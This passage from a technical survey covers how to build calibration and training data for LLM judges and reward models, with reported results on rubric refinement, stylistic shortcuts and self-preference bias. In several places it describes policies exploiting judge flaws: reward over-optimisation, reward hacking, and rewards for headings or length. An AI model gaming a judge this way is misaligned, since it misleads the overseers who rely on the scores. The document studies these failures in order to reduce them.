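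*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other LLM judges' scores to choose which subset of a pool humans should label. It draws 20 random subsets and measures how closely the tested judge's scores track the other judges' scores in each. Humans then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value in the whole pool. Across 15 datasets, the error in estimating the judge's reliability was 18.7% lower on average than with a random subset, and the method also beat sampling equally from each score. But the chosen subset is typical of the pool, so the top 1% is as rare in the subset as in the pool.

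### West-of-N

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known use of best-of-n to build data for a reward model. It drew 64 responses per prompt from the policy and used a preference model trained on human comparisons to find the best and worst in a knock-out tournament. It then trained a new reward model on an equal mix of these best-worst pairs, which no human had checked, and the human comparisons.

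The table gives their results for summaries of Reddit posts. The win rate is how often a separately trained model rated the summary that the reward model scored highest out of 64 above a single summary from the starting policy.

| Pairs added to the human data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
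| Best of n and a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst of n | 72.5% | 90.4% |

In the third row, the reward model's accuracy on human comparisons fell while the win rate rose. Those comparisons mostly involved responses the policy was unlikely to write, so accuracy on them was a poor indicator of how well the reward model identified the policy's best responses.

Pace and colleagues warned that sampling with a large n could exploit errors in the ranking model, but they saw no sign of this up to n = 64. Their policies had 2 and 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. West-of-N pairs are also better for training than for testing, because almost any judge can tell the best of 64 responses from the worst. A calibration set gains more from pairing the best response with the second best.

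### Selecting where judges disagree

If a second judge gives one of the terse answers a 9 and the tested judge gives it a 6, the gap singles that answer out among hundreds of others. Comparing judges' scores is therefore the easiest way to find underrated responses, though it can't reveal an error that all the judges share. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) traces the idea to active learning, where disagreement within a committee of models is used to choose examples for labelling.

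*Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026) applies a version of it to repeated runs of a judge. Of the 39 comparisons for human labelling, 21 were ones on which the runs disagreed, 12 had low confidence and six had high confidence. The judge matched the human majority on 26 of the 33 comparisons that had one, or 79%. This figure probably understates its agreement on ordinary comparisons, because the runs disagreed on more than half of the sample.

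Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a label helps most when it is unclear which of two responses is better. Uncertainty about the size of the quality gap is not enough reason to label a pair. Suppose the estimated gap between two answers is from 1 to 5, and the gap between two others is from −0.3 to 0.7. The first range is wider, but only the second includes zero, so the second pair is the better one to label. To test a judge at the top of the scale, a team would look for such near-ties among strong answers.

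It is less clear whether clever selection helps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing two answers per prompt from a pool written by 30 models. An LLM labelled the pairs, and the team trained a reward model on each resulting dataset. The table shows the gain on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, over a base score of 0.290. The team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

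| Pair selected | Gain |
|---|---|
| Two answers likely to be the best | +0.224 |
| Random | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.297 |
| Best and worst, after scoring all 30 | +0.318 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +0.339 |

Trying to pick the two best answers did worse than picking at random, apparently because the answers were too similar for the label to be very informative. This isn't evidence against filling a calibration set with strong answers, because a reward model in training has to learn coarse distinctions first. An LLM judge can usually make those already, but it is unclear whether it can make fine ones.

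Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, propose a rule that fits both cases, which is to sample densely between the responses that the reward model must tell apart. When they trained reward models to separate harmful from acceptable answers, extra responses from around the 15th percentile of quality helped most, and those from around the 85th hurt. They also found that 2,048 pairs built with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs built with n = 2, so the larger n needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses. However, the ranker made no errors because it was also the ground truth.

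*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters directly on preference pairs, chosen either at random or by a rule based on the policy's own uncertainty. The rule brought no consistent improvement, and each update took about 20 times as long. It clearly helped only a small model whose general abilities sometimes collapsed under random selection. Oh and colleagues tested a single rule and measured the trained policy rather than the judge, so their result is better evidence that such rules can be slow than that they would fail to improve a calibration set.

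### Getting better responses from the same policy

All these methods choose among responses the policy has already written, but a team can also change how the policy writes them. It can let the policy reason for longer, or have it criticise and rewrite a draft, and put only the final answer in the pool. This produces answers that the policy would rarely reach in one attempt, but they may also be longer or more polished in ways unrelated to quality. Zhang and colleagues class such responses as off-policy for this reason, and warn that a reward model trained on them may learn superficial features. A team can check the answers by computing how probable each one is under the policy's ordinary sampling. Pace and colleagues found that dropping the least probable pairs improved their reward model's choice among the policy's responses.

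Raising the temperature is a cruder method. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable next word. If there are two possible next words and one has a 10% chance at a temperature of 1, its chance rises to 19% at 1.5 and falls to 4% at 0.7. Over hundreds of words, a high temperature yields more unusual answers, some of them excellent, but also many more mistakes. The judge may then look accurate only because the bad answers are easy to spot. Pace and colleagues sampled at 0.7 for both their pairs and training, which keeps the two kinds of response comparable.

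Responses from later checkpoints of a training run are the most similar to those the judge will have to grade. To collect them, the team trains the policy for a while with the current judge, saves it at intervals, and labels responses from each saved version. Under the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues' theorem, about 9.5% of the fully trained policy's responses at β = 0.1 score as high as the starting model's top 1%. At β = 0.02, the share is 39%. If the judge ranks correctly, finding 50 responses of that quality takes about 525 labels at β = 0.1 or 127 at β = 0.02, compared with 5,000 for the starting model.

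If the judge ranks badly, the checkpoints produce more and more responses that it overrates, which makes those errors easier to find. Good responses that the judge underrates become rarer with every training step, so samples from the checkpoints tend to miss them, as does best-of-n with the tested judge. Pace and colleagues nevertheless had encouraging results when they repeated West-of-N on policies that had already been through reinforcement learning. The reward model gained less accuracy on the old human comparisons but became markedly better at picking the best of 64 new responses.

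### What the policy cannot write

A quantile describes a response's rank within one policy's output. The top 1% of a weak policy's medical answers may still be poor answers, and no choice of n changes that. Pukdee and colleagues' formula for best-of-n makes the limit exact. The probability that it returns a given response y is

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the chance that a random response is no better than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it is worse. With no ties, the two differ only by the probability of y itself. If the policy never writes y, they are equal and the result is zero for every n. If the policy writes y once in a million attempts, the team needs about 693,000 draws for an even chance of seeing it.

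Suppose the policy has never learned of a dangerous interaction between two drugs. All its answers to a question about them omit the warning, so the team can't tell from physicians' labels on those answers whether the judge would reward one that included it. This hardly matters early in training, when the judge won't have to score such an answer, but it does once the policy can produce one, for instance after further training on newer medical texts. To test the judge before then, the team needs an answer with the warning from another source.

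## What does sampling from a stronger model add, and what does it distort?

A stronger model can often supply answers that the policy can't write, such as one that warns of a dangerous drug interaction. But its answers also differ from the policy's in length, layout and phrasing, and a judge tuned on them may learn to reward these stylistic differences.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use the content of strong answers without their style. They had a language model compare strong answers and turn the differences into rubric criteria. During training, the judge applies these criteria and never sees the strong answers.

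### Refining a rubric from pairs of strong answers

The method builds a separate rubric for each prompt.

1. A proposer model, here GPT-4.1, reads the prompt and writes an initial rubric of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3.
2. Other models supply a pool of answers to the prompt. The current rubric scores them all, and the two highest-scoring answers form a pair.
3. The proposer reads the pair and the current rubric, looks for what distinguishes the two answers, and adds, rewords, splits or deletes criteria accordingly.
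4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new rubric.

GPT-4.1 is instructed to write criteria that each test one thing and that a judge can check without looking anything up. As a rule of thumb, an answer should fail about half of them, which helps limit saturation.

One of the medical prompts describes a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes and called it an emergency. Both scored 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion requiring the answer to call for an urgent CT or MRI scan, and another about which other nerves the clot might affect. Only the first answer met these, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

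GPT-4.1 is not told which of the two answers is better, so its own judgement serves as the label, even though no labels appear in the data. The second answer explained how an infection travels backwards through the veins of the face, but the new rubric has no criterion for that.

An excellent answer that the current rubric underrates won't reach the top two, so the proposer won't get an example of what the rubric missed. Best-of-n sampling by the tested judge has the same problem. This problem does less harm in a pool of strong answers than in the policy's own output, because the two answers that reach the proposer are still likely to be good.

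### Results in training

Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-8B-Base, on 5,000 prompts from each of three collections: hand-filtered general prompts, prompts from the public model-comparison site LMArena, and medical questions. GPT-4.1-mini checked the policy's answers against the criteria. After training, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts from each collection with those of Qwen3-8B, a fully trained model of the same size. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answer.

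The experiment varied the answers that the proposer compared. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, and "great" answers came from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the diverse pool, the team collected 16 answers per prompt from a list of 16 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The last column shows scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with human-written criteria.

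| Rubric | General | LMArena | Medical | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Every column rises from the initial rubric to the last row. Each win rate is based on 1,000 comparisons, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about two percentage points. The total gains, from 5.4 points on LMArena to 12.7 on the medical questions, are well beyond that, but the gains from individual steps are less certain. Replacing a good pair with a great one added 3.3 points on the general set and 4.1 on the medical set, but only 0.3 on LMArena. Compared with four pairs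 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the diverse pool added 3.0 points on the medical set, and 1.0 and 0.4 on the other two. Only the medical gain from diversity is large enough to take seriously, and even that could be chance.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to imitate example answers, reached 35.9% on the general set and 25.8% on the medical questions. Both scores were higher than those from reinforcement learning with the initial rubric or with the rubric from one good pair. Reinforcement learning clearly beat fine-tuning only when the rubric's proposer had compared several great pairs.

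In longer runs on the medical prompts, the reward rose similarly with every rubric. But the win rate began to fall after about 60 steps with the initial rubric or one refined on a single pair, and after about 160 steps with the rubric refined on the diverse pool. Better rubrics delayed reward over-optimisation but did not prevent it, and the reward curve did not show when it began.

The general set leaves out creative writing and other open-ended requests because Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts for which one answer can be objectively better. The prompts they kept are the ones best suited to checklists, so the gains may be smaller for requests like a bedtime story.

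### How well the rubrics rank strong answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested the rubrics directly on 1,000 of the training prompts. For each prompt, they took two answers from Qwen3-8B (a strong pair) and two from the untrained policy (a weak pair), then checked whether the rubric and the reference judge ranked each pair the same way.

| Rubric | Strong pairs | Weak pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
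| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The accuracy figures for strong pairs are below the 50% expected from guessing, but they count ties as errors. For example, a rubric that ties on 40% of pairs and ranks two-thirds of the rest correctly has an accuracy of 40%. The initial rubrics mostly cover basics that two strong answers both get right, so ties are likely.

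This way of counting also makes the improvement harder to interpret. If the same rubric broke every tie at random, its accuracy would rise from 40% to 60% without any new information about quality. A refined rubric has more criteria and will usually tie less often, so some of the rise from 40.3% to 49.2% may come from fewer ties rather than better judgement. The win rates are stronger evidence, because random tie-breaking would only have added noise to training.

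The diverse pool trained the better policy, although its rubrics did slightly worse on strong pairs than rubrics from four Gemini pairs. The 1.3-point gap is within sampling error, so it may not be real. If it is, one possible reason is that the strong test pairs all came from one model, while the diverse rubrics drew on differences among 16 models. Another is that the diverse rubrics ranked weak pairs best, and the policy mostly writes weak answers early in training.

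The proposer also split complex criteria into parts or demanded better verification more often when given great pairs, and penalised obvious mistakes or accepted several approaches more often when given good ones. Most kinds of edit, though, were divided almost evenly between the two. The largest imbalance was in correcting rubric errors, where good pairs accounted for 67%, but these corrections made up only 0.9% of all edits. The quality of the answers seems to have changed which facts the criteria required more than the kind of criteria.

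### GPT-4.1 as author and examiner

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided which policy won. The team deliberately used one model for both so that disagreements between proposer and judge couldn't obscure the effect of the answers they were comparing. That's reasonable for this purpose, but it means the win rates measure how well training transferred GPT-4.1's preferences to the policy. If GPT-4.1 has a mistaken preference, a better rubric will express it more fully and raise the win rate.

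HealthBench partly checks whether the medical gain reflects only GPT-4.1's preferences, because GPT-4.1 did not write the benchmark's criteria. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the diverse pool, so at least some of the gain was not specific to those preferences. A single good pair raised the medical win rate by 0.7 points but lowered the HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.291. Both changes are small, and together they provide no evidence that comparing two mediocre answers helped.

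HealthBench isn't fully independent either. A language model judges whether responses meet its criteria, and it is a weighted checklist like the reward. A policy that has learned to mention many specific items may score well on any such list. There is no comparable check for the general prompts, so GPT-4.1's verdicts are the only evidence for those gains.

### When the judge learns to recognise the author

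Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its data but has no real connection to the task. *DynaCF* (2026) lists the usual shortcuts in reward models, including length, formatting, confident wording and template-like phrases. Answers sampled from a stronger model make shortcuts easy to learn because they combine higher quality with that model's usual style.

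Suppose the medical team builds a calibration set from 100 answers by a stronger model and 100 by the policy. The stronger model uses headings in 90 of its answers, and the policy in 10. Headings are unrelated to quality within either group.

| Answers | Number | Accepted by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, with headings | 90 | 81 |
| Stronger model, without headings | 10 | 9 |
| Policy, with headings | 10 | 3 |
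| Policy, without headings | 90 | 27 |

A rule that accepts every answer with headings agrees with the physicians on 148 of the 200 answers (74%) and has an AUROC of 0.75. A team choosing between several judge prompts could therefore easily pick one that rewards headings. But on the policy's own answers, the rule's AUROC is 0.5. Training the policy against this rule would teach it to use headings without improving its answers.

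RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, has a similar problem. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the preferred solutions in its mathematics part put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the word "Answer", so a reward model could do well there by detecting the box.

The same paper shows how strong such habits can be. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on human preferences between answers in English and another on preferences in other languages. They tested both on RM-Bench, another benchmark, which pairs correct answers with flawed versions. When both answers were short, the English model preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the flawed answer was long, and to 54.9% when it also had headings, bold text or lists. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 76.7%. People had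 labelled all the training pairs, so human labels alone don't prevent a reward model from learning to favour long, formatted answers.

It's less clear how much this harms the policy. Wang and colleagues used both models as rewards and tested the resulting policies on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Training with the English model raised the starting model's score from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 for the multilingual one. The experiment can't show whether a preference for long answers does little damage or the LLM judge that scores Arena Hard has the same preference.

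Zhang and colleagues tested strong-model data more directly. For each medical training prompt, they sampled two answers from the policy or two from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 chose the better one. They trained conventional reward models on these pairs, then used each reward model to train a policy.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Medical win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| From the policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
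| From Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training the reward model on the Gemini pairs alone produced a worse policy on both measures than training it on the policy's own pairs. Using both sets of pairs raised the win rate by 3.9 points but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Gemini pairs taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to an LLM judge.

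That is a plausible reading, but the experiment didn't vary style separately from content. A reward model trained only on excellent answers may fail because its training data contained no poor ones. The combined set was also twice as large, and GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the policies, so some of the increase in win rate could come from a closer fit to GPT-4.1's preferences.

The paper also notes that other groups have trained good reward models on off-policy answers, but with up to 20 million samples, compared with about 5,000 in this study. It argues that a conventional reward model needs many varied examples before it stops relying on accidental features, and that specialised fields such as medicine rarely have that many. With a rubric, by contrast, one comparison can be enough to write down a general principle.

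A calibration set for an LLM judge falls between these cases. A Platt fit can't learn to look for headings, but it may learn the wrong relation between scores and quality if one author supplied most of the good answers. Using the set to choose a judge prompt allows more shortcuts, and fine-tuning on it allows the most.

Rubrics reduce the problem but don't remove it. Zhang and colleagues describe them as insensitive to irrelevant features by design, and most of the criteria shown in their paper concern medical content. But one requires "clear separation between diagnosis, reasoning, differential diagnoses, and any disclaimers", which concerns layout. The most common edit, at 16.7%, was to require an explicit statement or justification, and longer answers meet such criteria more easily.

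### When generator, labeller and judge are related

Language models also tend to rate their own answers, or those of models from their own family, more highly than other judges do. This self-preference bias is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this problem by comparing different judges' ranks for the same answer. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The bias is

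average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author,

where rank 1 is best. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the others did, and all eight models favoured themselves, including those whose answers the panel ranked low. The bias persisted when the judges had no scoring criteria. Telling them who had written each answer reduced it slightly, by 0.09 positions. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

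No physician ranked the answers, so these figures measure disagreement between models, and a model could sometimes be right about its own answer. They still suggest that self-preference doesn't depend on the judge being given the author's name. One likely source is that a model recommends the treatment it rates as correct, then rewards the same treatment when judging. Rewriting the answer in a neutral style would not change that.

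Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, based part of their study on tasks where software can check every criterion objectively, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a test. For each of 12 judges, they measured how often it passed a criterion that the answer had failed, and divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference bias.

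On programming tasks, most judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. Although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, its lenient mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own programs. The ratio stayed above 7 in most groups of similarly difficult programs, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. On instructions such as "no commas", the ratios were closer to 1 and mostly not statistically significant.

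HealthBench has no such objective standard, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority verdict of five judges. GPT-5 scored its own responses about 4 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. Across the judges, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication or emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. A team might most want an LLM judge for the communication and referral criteria, because they are hard to check any other way.

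Some judges don't favor their own answers. The two Llama judges in that study were stricter with their own HealthBench answers than with those of unrelated models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found positive self-bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two weaker Claude models, and negative self-bias in Llama 3 8B. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges prefer answers from their own model family, using answers from Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models. After subtracting the human scores and the average tendency of judges from other families, it found preferences of at most 0.035 standard deviations in either direction, none of them statistically significant. So a team has to measure self-preference in its own judge and can't assume a standard correction.

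For a calibration set, it matters which models are related. If the judge and the generator are related but physicians supply the labels, the bias will be visible where the judge overrates answers that the physicians reject. If the labeller and the generator are related, the labels will be too favourable, and tuning on them will make the judge too favourable as well. If the labeller and the judge are related, they will agree too often, and comparing them will not reveal the errors they share.

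That last arrangement is common in research. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold judge was a Qwen3 model, and the proxy judges came from the same family and were trained on labels derived from the gold judge. The paper therefore limits its main result to that gold judge. It also suggests that fine-tuned judges may return to the preferences of their original models as the policy's answers change. Related judges could then agree more and more while true quality stayed the same.

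A judge and a policy can also be related through training data. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured models trained on text the judge had generated. A GPT judge may therefore favour a policy that was trained on GPT answers before reinforcement learning, even if another company made the policy.

During training, a constant bonus from a related judge cancels out, like any other constant leniency. The bias matters when it varies within a group of answers to the same prompt, because the answers most like the judge's own then receive the largest bonus and the policy drifts towards them. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking for reasons like this, but they did not train a policy to test it. In a calibration set with several generators, even a constant bonus doesn't cancel, because only some generators' answers receive it.

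### Using strong answers more safely

Using several generators makes it harder for a judge to succeed by recognising one of them. In Zhang and colleagues' diverse pool, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most common source in the final round of refinement, with only 13.6% of the answers. Wang and colleagues used 17 models for their dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, but the two answers in each pair came from different models, so a reward model could still learn which models usually win.

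Including both good and bad answers from every generator addresses this. In the example with headings, if the team chose answers so that physicians accepted half of each model's, the heading rule would agree with the physicians 50% of the time, no better than chance. The team can also calculate AUROC separately for each generator, which would have revealed the problem in the original set.

Bad answers from a strong model are rare, but the team can make them. RM-Bench takes correct answers from GPT-4o and inserts targeted errors, sometimes by changing one word, and people verify both versions. The medical team could take an excellent answer and change a dose or delete the warning about the drug interaction. The author, length and layout stay almost the same, so the judge has to rely on the content. Such pairs test whether the judge detects an inserted mistake, but not whether it can tell an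 excellent answer from a merely good one. To test that, the team needs two unaltered answers from the same strong model, with a physician's preference between them.

Another option is to have one model rewrite all the answers in a common style. Rewriting can drop a caveat or correct an error, so the physicians should label the rewritten versions rather than carry over the old labels. Rewriting also removes the style of the answers that the judge will score during training, so the rewrites are most useful alongside the originals. When the physicians give both versions the same verdict, the change in the judge's score estimates how much the judge responds to style.

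*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes two checks of this kind. The first is to train a simple classifier on stylistic features alone and test whether it can tell preferred answers from rejected ones. If it can, a judge could use the same shortcut. The second is to compare reward models' accuracy before and after paraphrasing. The first check needs no judge, so a team can run it as soon as the labels are ready and fix the set before tuning anything.

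None of these steps removes a bias that comes from shared beliefs. To remove it, the labels should come from people, or at least from a model family that supplied neither the judge nor most of the answers. A panel of judges from different families also helps. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference, though it didn't eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as its members. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. Self-preference was also much stronger when a judge compared two answers side by side than when it scored them separately, so separate scoring is safer if one of the answers comes from the judge's own model family.

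The set also needs answers from the policy, however good the others are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models accurate on off-policy answers but inaccurate on the policy's own were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking. Strong-model answers can supply the missing warning about a drug interaction and the criterion that rewards it. The team still has to test whether the judge ranks the policy's own answers correctly with that criterion, and it should report that accuracy separately from the accuracy on the other answers.

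## What does curation by hand add, and how does it compare?

People can write responses for a calibration set, choose them from existing material, or label them. In the medical example, a physician could write an ideal answer to the question about chest tightness, pick good and bad replies from an archive of letters to patients, or grade the policy's answers. Writing can supply an answer that no available model produces, such as one that includes the warning about two drugs that the models leave out. Choosing takes little work if readers have already judged the material. Human labels don't depend on beliefs the judge shares with other models.

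### Answers that experts write

A team can have the judge score an expert's answer, to check whether it rates excellent work highly. The team can also put the expert's answer in the judge's prompt as a reference, so that the judge can compare the policy's answer with a correct one. Most of the evidence concerns this second use.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with worked answers. One question was how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts. Each question and answer took about an hour to write, clean and verify. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark for which GPT-4 had written the reference answers. Fifteen of those reference answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so the team corrected them by hand. Six models then answered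 all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer, counting it as incorrect if any part was wrong. The team dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict.

LLM judges marked the same answers. The study measures their agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Without a correct reference, judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from two on questions it couldn't answer, using its own answer as the reference cut kappa from 0.86 to 0.16. This matters for the upper tail, because the judge often could not have written the best answers to a hard question. With expert references, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without them.

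That leaves open whether a person has to write the reference. Krumdick and colleagues could compare several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference in the judge's prompt | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 ± 0.06 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 ± 0.07 |
| None | 0.46 ± 0.08 |
| An answer to a different question | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
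| Written by an expert, then altered to be wrong | 0.21 ± 0.06 |

The verified GPT-4o answers gave about two-thirds of the benefit of the expert ones, and the two intervals overlap. A wrong reference was much worse than none. Most of the value therefore seems to come from having someone competent check the reference, whoever wrote it. However, the comparison excludes the questions GPT-4o got wrong, for which it had no correct answer to verify. A current model would probably get fewer wrong than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

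*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested references on more open-ended instructions. Eleven judges weaker than GPT-4o chose the better of two answers in 1,385 human-labelled comparisons. Their average accuracy was 73.7% with the team's prompt for judging without a reference, and 79.1% when the prompt included GPT-4o's answer and explained how to use it. Adding GPT-4o's answer to an existing prompt with little guidance gave only 74.0%. The weakest judges usually gained most. Compared with a standard prompt, Llama 3 8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, and Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.2% to 85.9%.

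For judges as strong as GPT-4o, the team had an expert revise GPT-4o's references for 23 comparisons that GPT-4o had judged wrongly. The expert did not see the answers the judges would compare. With the revised references, four strong judges each got five or six more of the test's 319 comparisons right, a gain of 1.6 to 1.9 points. GPT-4o's own gain is partly due to how the comparisons were chosen, because it had already got all 23 wrong and new references could not lower its score. The paper's abstract calls these references human-written, but they are machine drafts that the expert corrected. The result suggests that correcting faulty references helps a strong judge, though it is based on very few cases.

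References written by experts cost far more than those written by a model. Shi and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, write 60,000 references for about 40 US dollars. At an hour each, experts would need 60,000 hours to write that many.

If physicians wrote all the excellent answers in the medical set, the judge could use their style as a shortcut, just as it can with a stronger model's. Altered answers like those in Krumdick and colleagues' study, which keep the expert's style but reach a wrong result, would guard against this. Model-written references also have a recognizable style. *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial reports, partly relies on them and proposes that future versions use either independent human-written references or judge calibration sets that exclude the model families involved in producing or grading the data.

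### Answers that readers or filters choose

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) assembled a set of stories that some people wrote and others labelled, all without pay. The stories come from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. Fein and colleagues paired the stories as follows.

1. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, as well as very short and very long ones.
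2. They kept a pair only if the upvotes differed by at least 25% and the more popular story was also the later one. Its lead then couldn't come from having been online for longer.
3. The more popular story was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side.

This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The filters mattered more than the size of the training set. Small reward models trained on looser sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs levelled off at 65% accuracy without the timing rule and at 70% without the length rule. Without the length rule, they also learned to score the longer story higher. The test pairs passed the same filters, which gives the filtered training set some advantage.

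The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs, and small open models agreed on 56% to 60%. Reward models trained on the set reached 78%. Training a judge to explain its reasoning before its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%. These judges are old, but the pattern is still useful because it shows that training on tens of thousands of suitable human preferences let models of about 8 billion parameters match the votes more often than a much more capable untrained model.

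This may not carry over well to stories written by a policy. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred the story ranked best only 56.4% of the time, though telling the best of 64 from the worst should be easy, as with West-of-N pairs. Fein and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the reward model works on new stories, but it is weak evidence for a model that scored 78% on human-written pairs. Part of the drop may come from the change of readers, or from generated stories being close in quality. Even so, a team that plans to use a judge to reward stories written by a model shouldn't rely on the judge's accuracy on human-written ones.

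Votes also reflect the taste of one community. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. A policy trained on those votes would presumably write more twists, even for users who don't want them.

Software can also do much of the choosing. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) started with 10,000 comparisons from an existing preference dataset and had a judge decide each one three times. It kept the 1,496 that the judge got wrong at least once, merged near-duplicate instructions to leave 870, and filtered for correct labels to leave 707. It then had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explain the verdict on each and fine-tuned small judges on the explanations.

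| RewardBench accuracy | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 90.4% | 91.8% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| Hard chat | 44.7% | 67.1% | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| Safety | 76.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Reasoning | 63.4% | 64.2% | 77.3% | 74.5% |
| Overall | 68.8% | 76.5% | 77.4% | 80.0% |

So 707 examples were enough to improve the judges substantially on hard conversations, but Qwen's accuracy fell on the other three categories. This is a predictable risk of choosing examples because the judge fails on them. The table doesn't separate the effect of the selection from that of DeepSeek-R1's explanations, and RewardBench has the formatting flaws described earlier. A set chosen this way also can't be used to estimate the judge's average error, because the judge makes far more errors on it than it normally would.

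### Answers that experts label

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues give three reasons for using human labels rather than GPT-4's. GPT-4 was only 86.0% accurate on RewardBench, which limits the quality of anything it labels. It also favours its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it, and OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of data its models have labelled. Wang and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists to label data, although they have the strongest models.

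The first reason is weaker now, because the best reward models score above 95% on the same benchmark. Self-preference remains a problem in newer models, as Pombal and colleagues found with GPT-5. The hiring shows that companies think specialists are worth paying for, but it doesn't show for which tasks.

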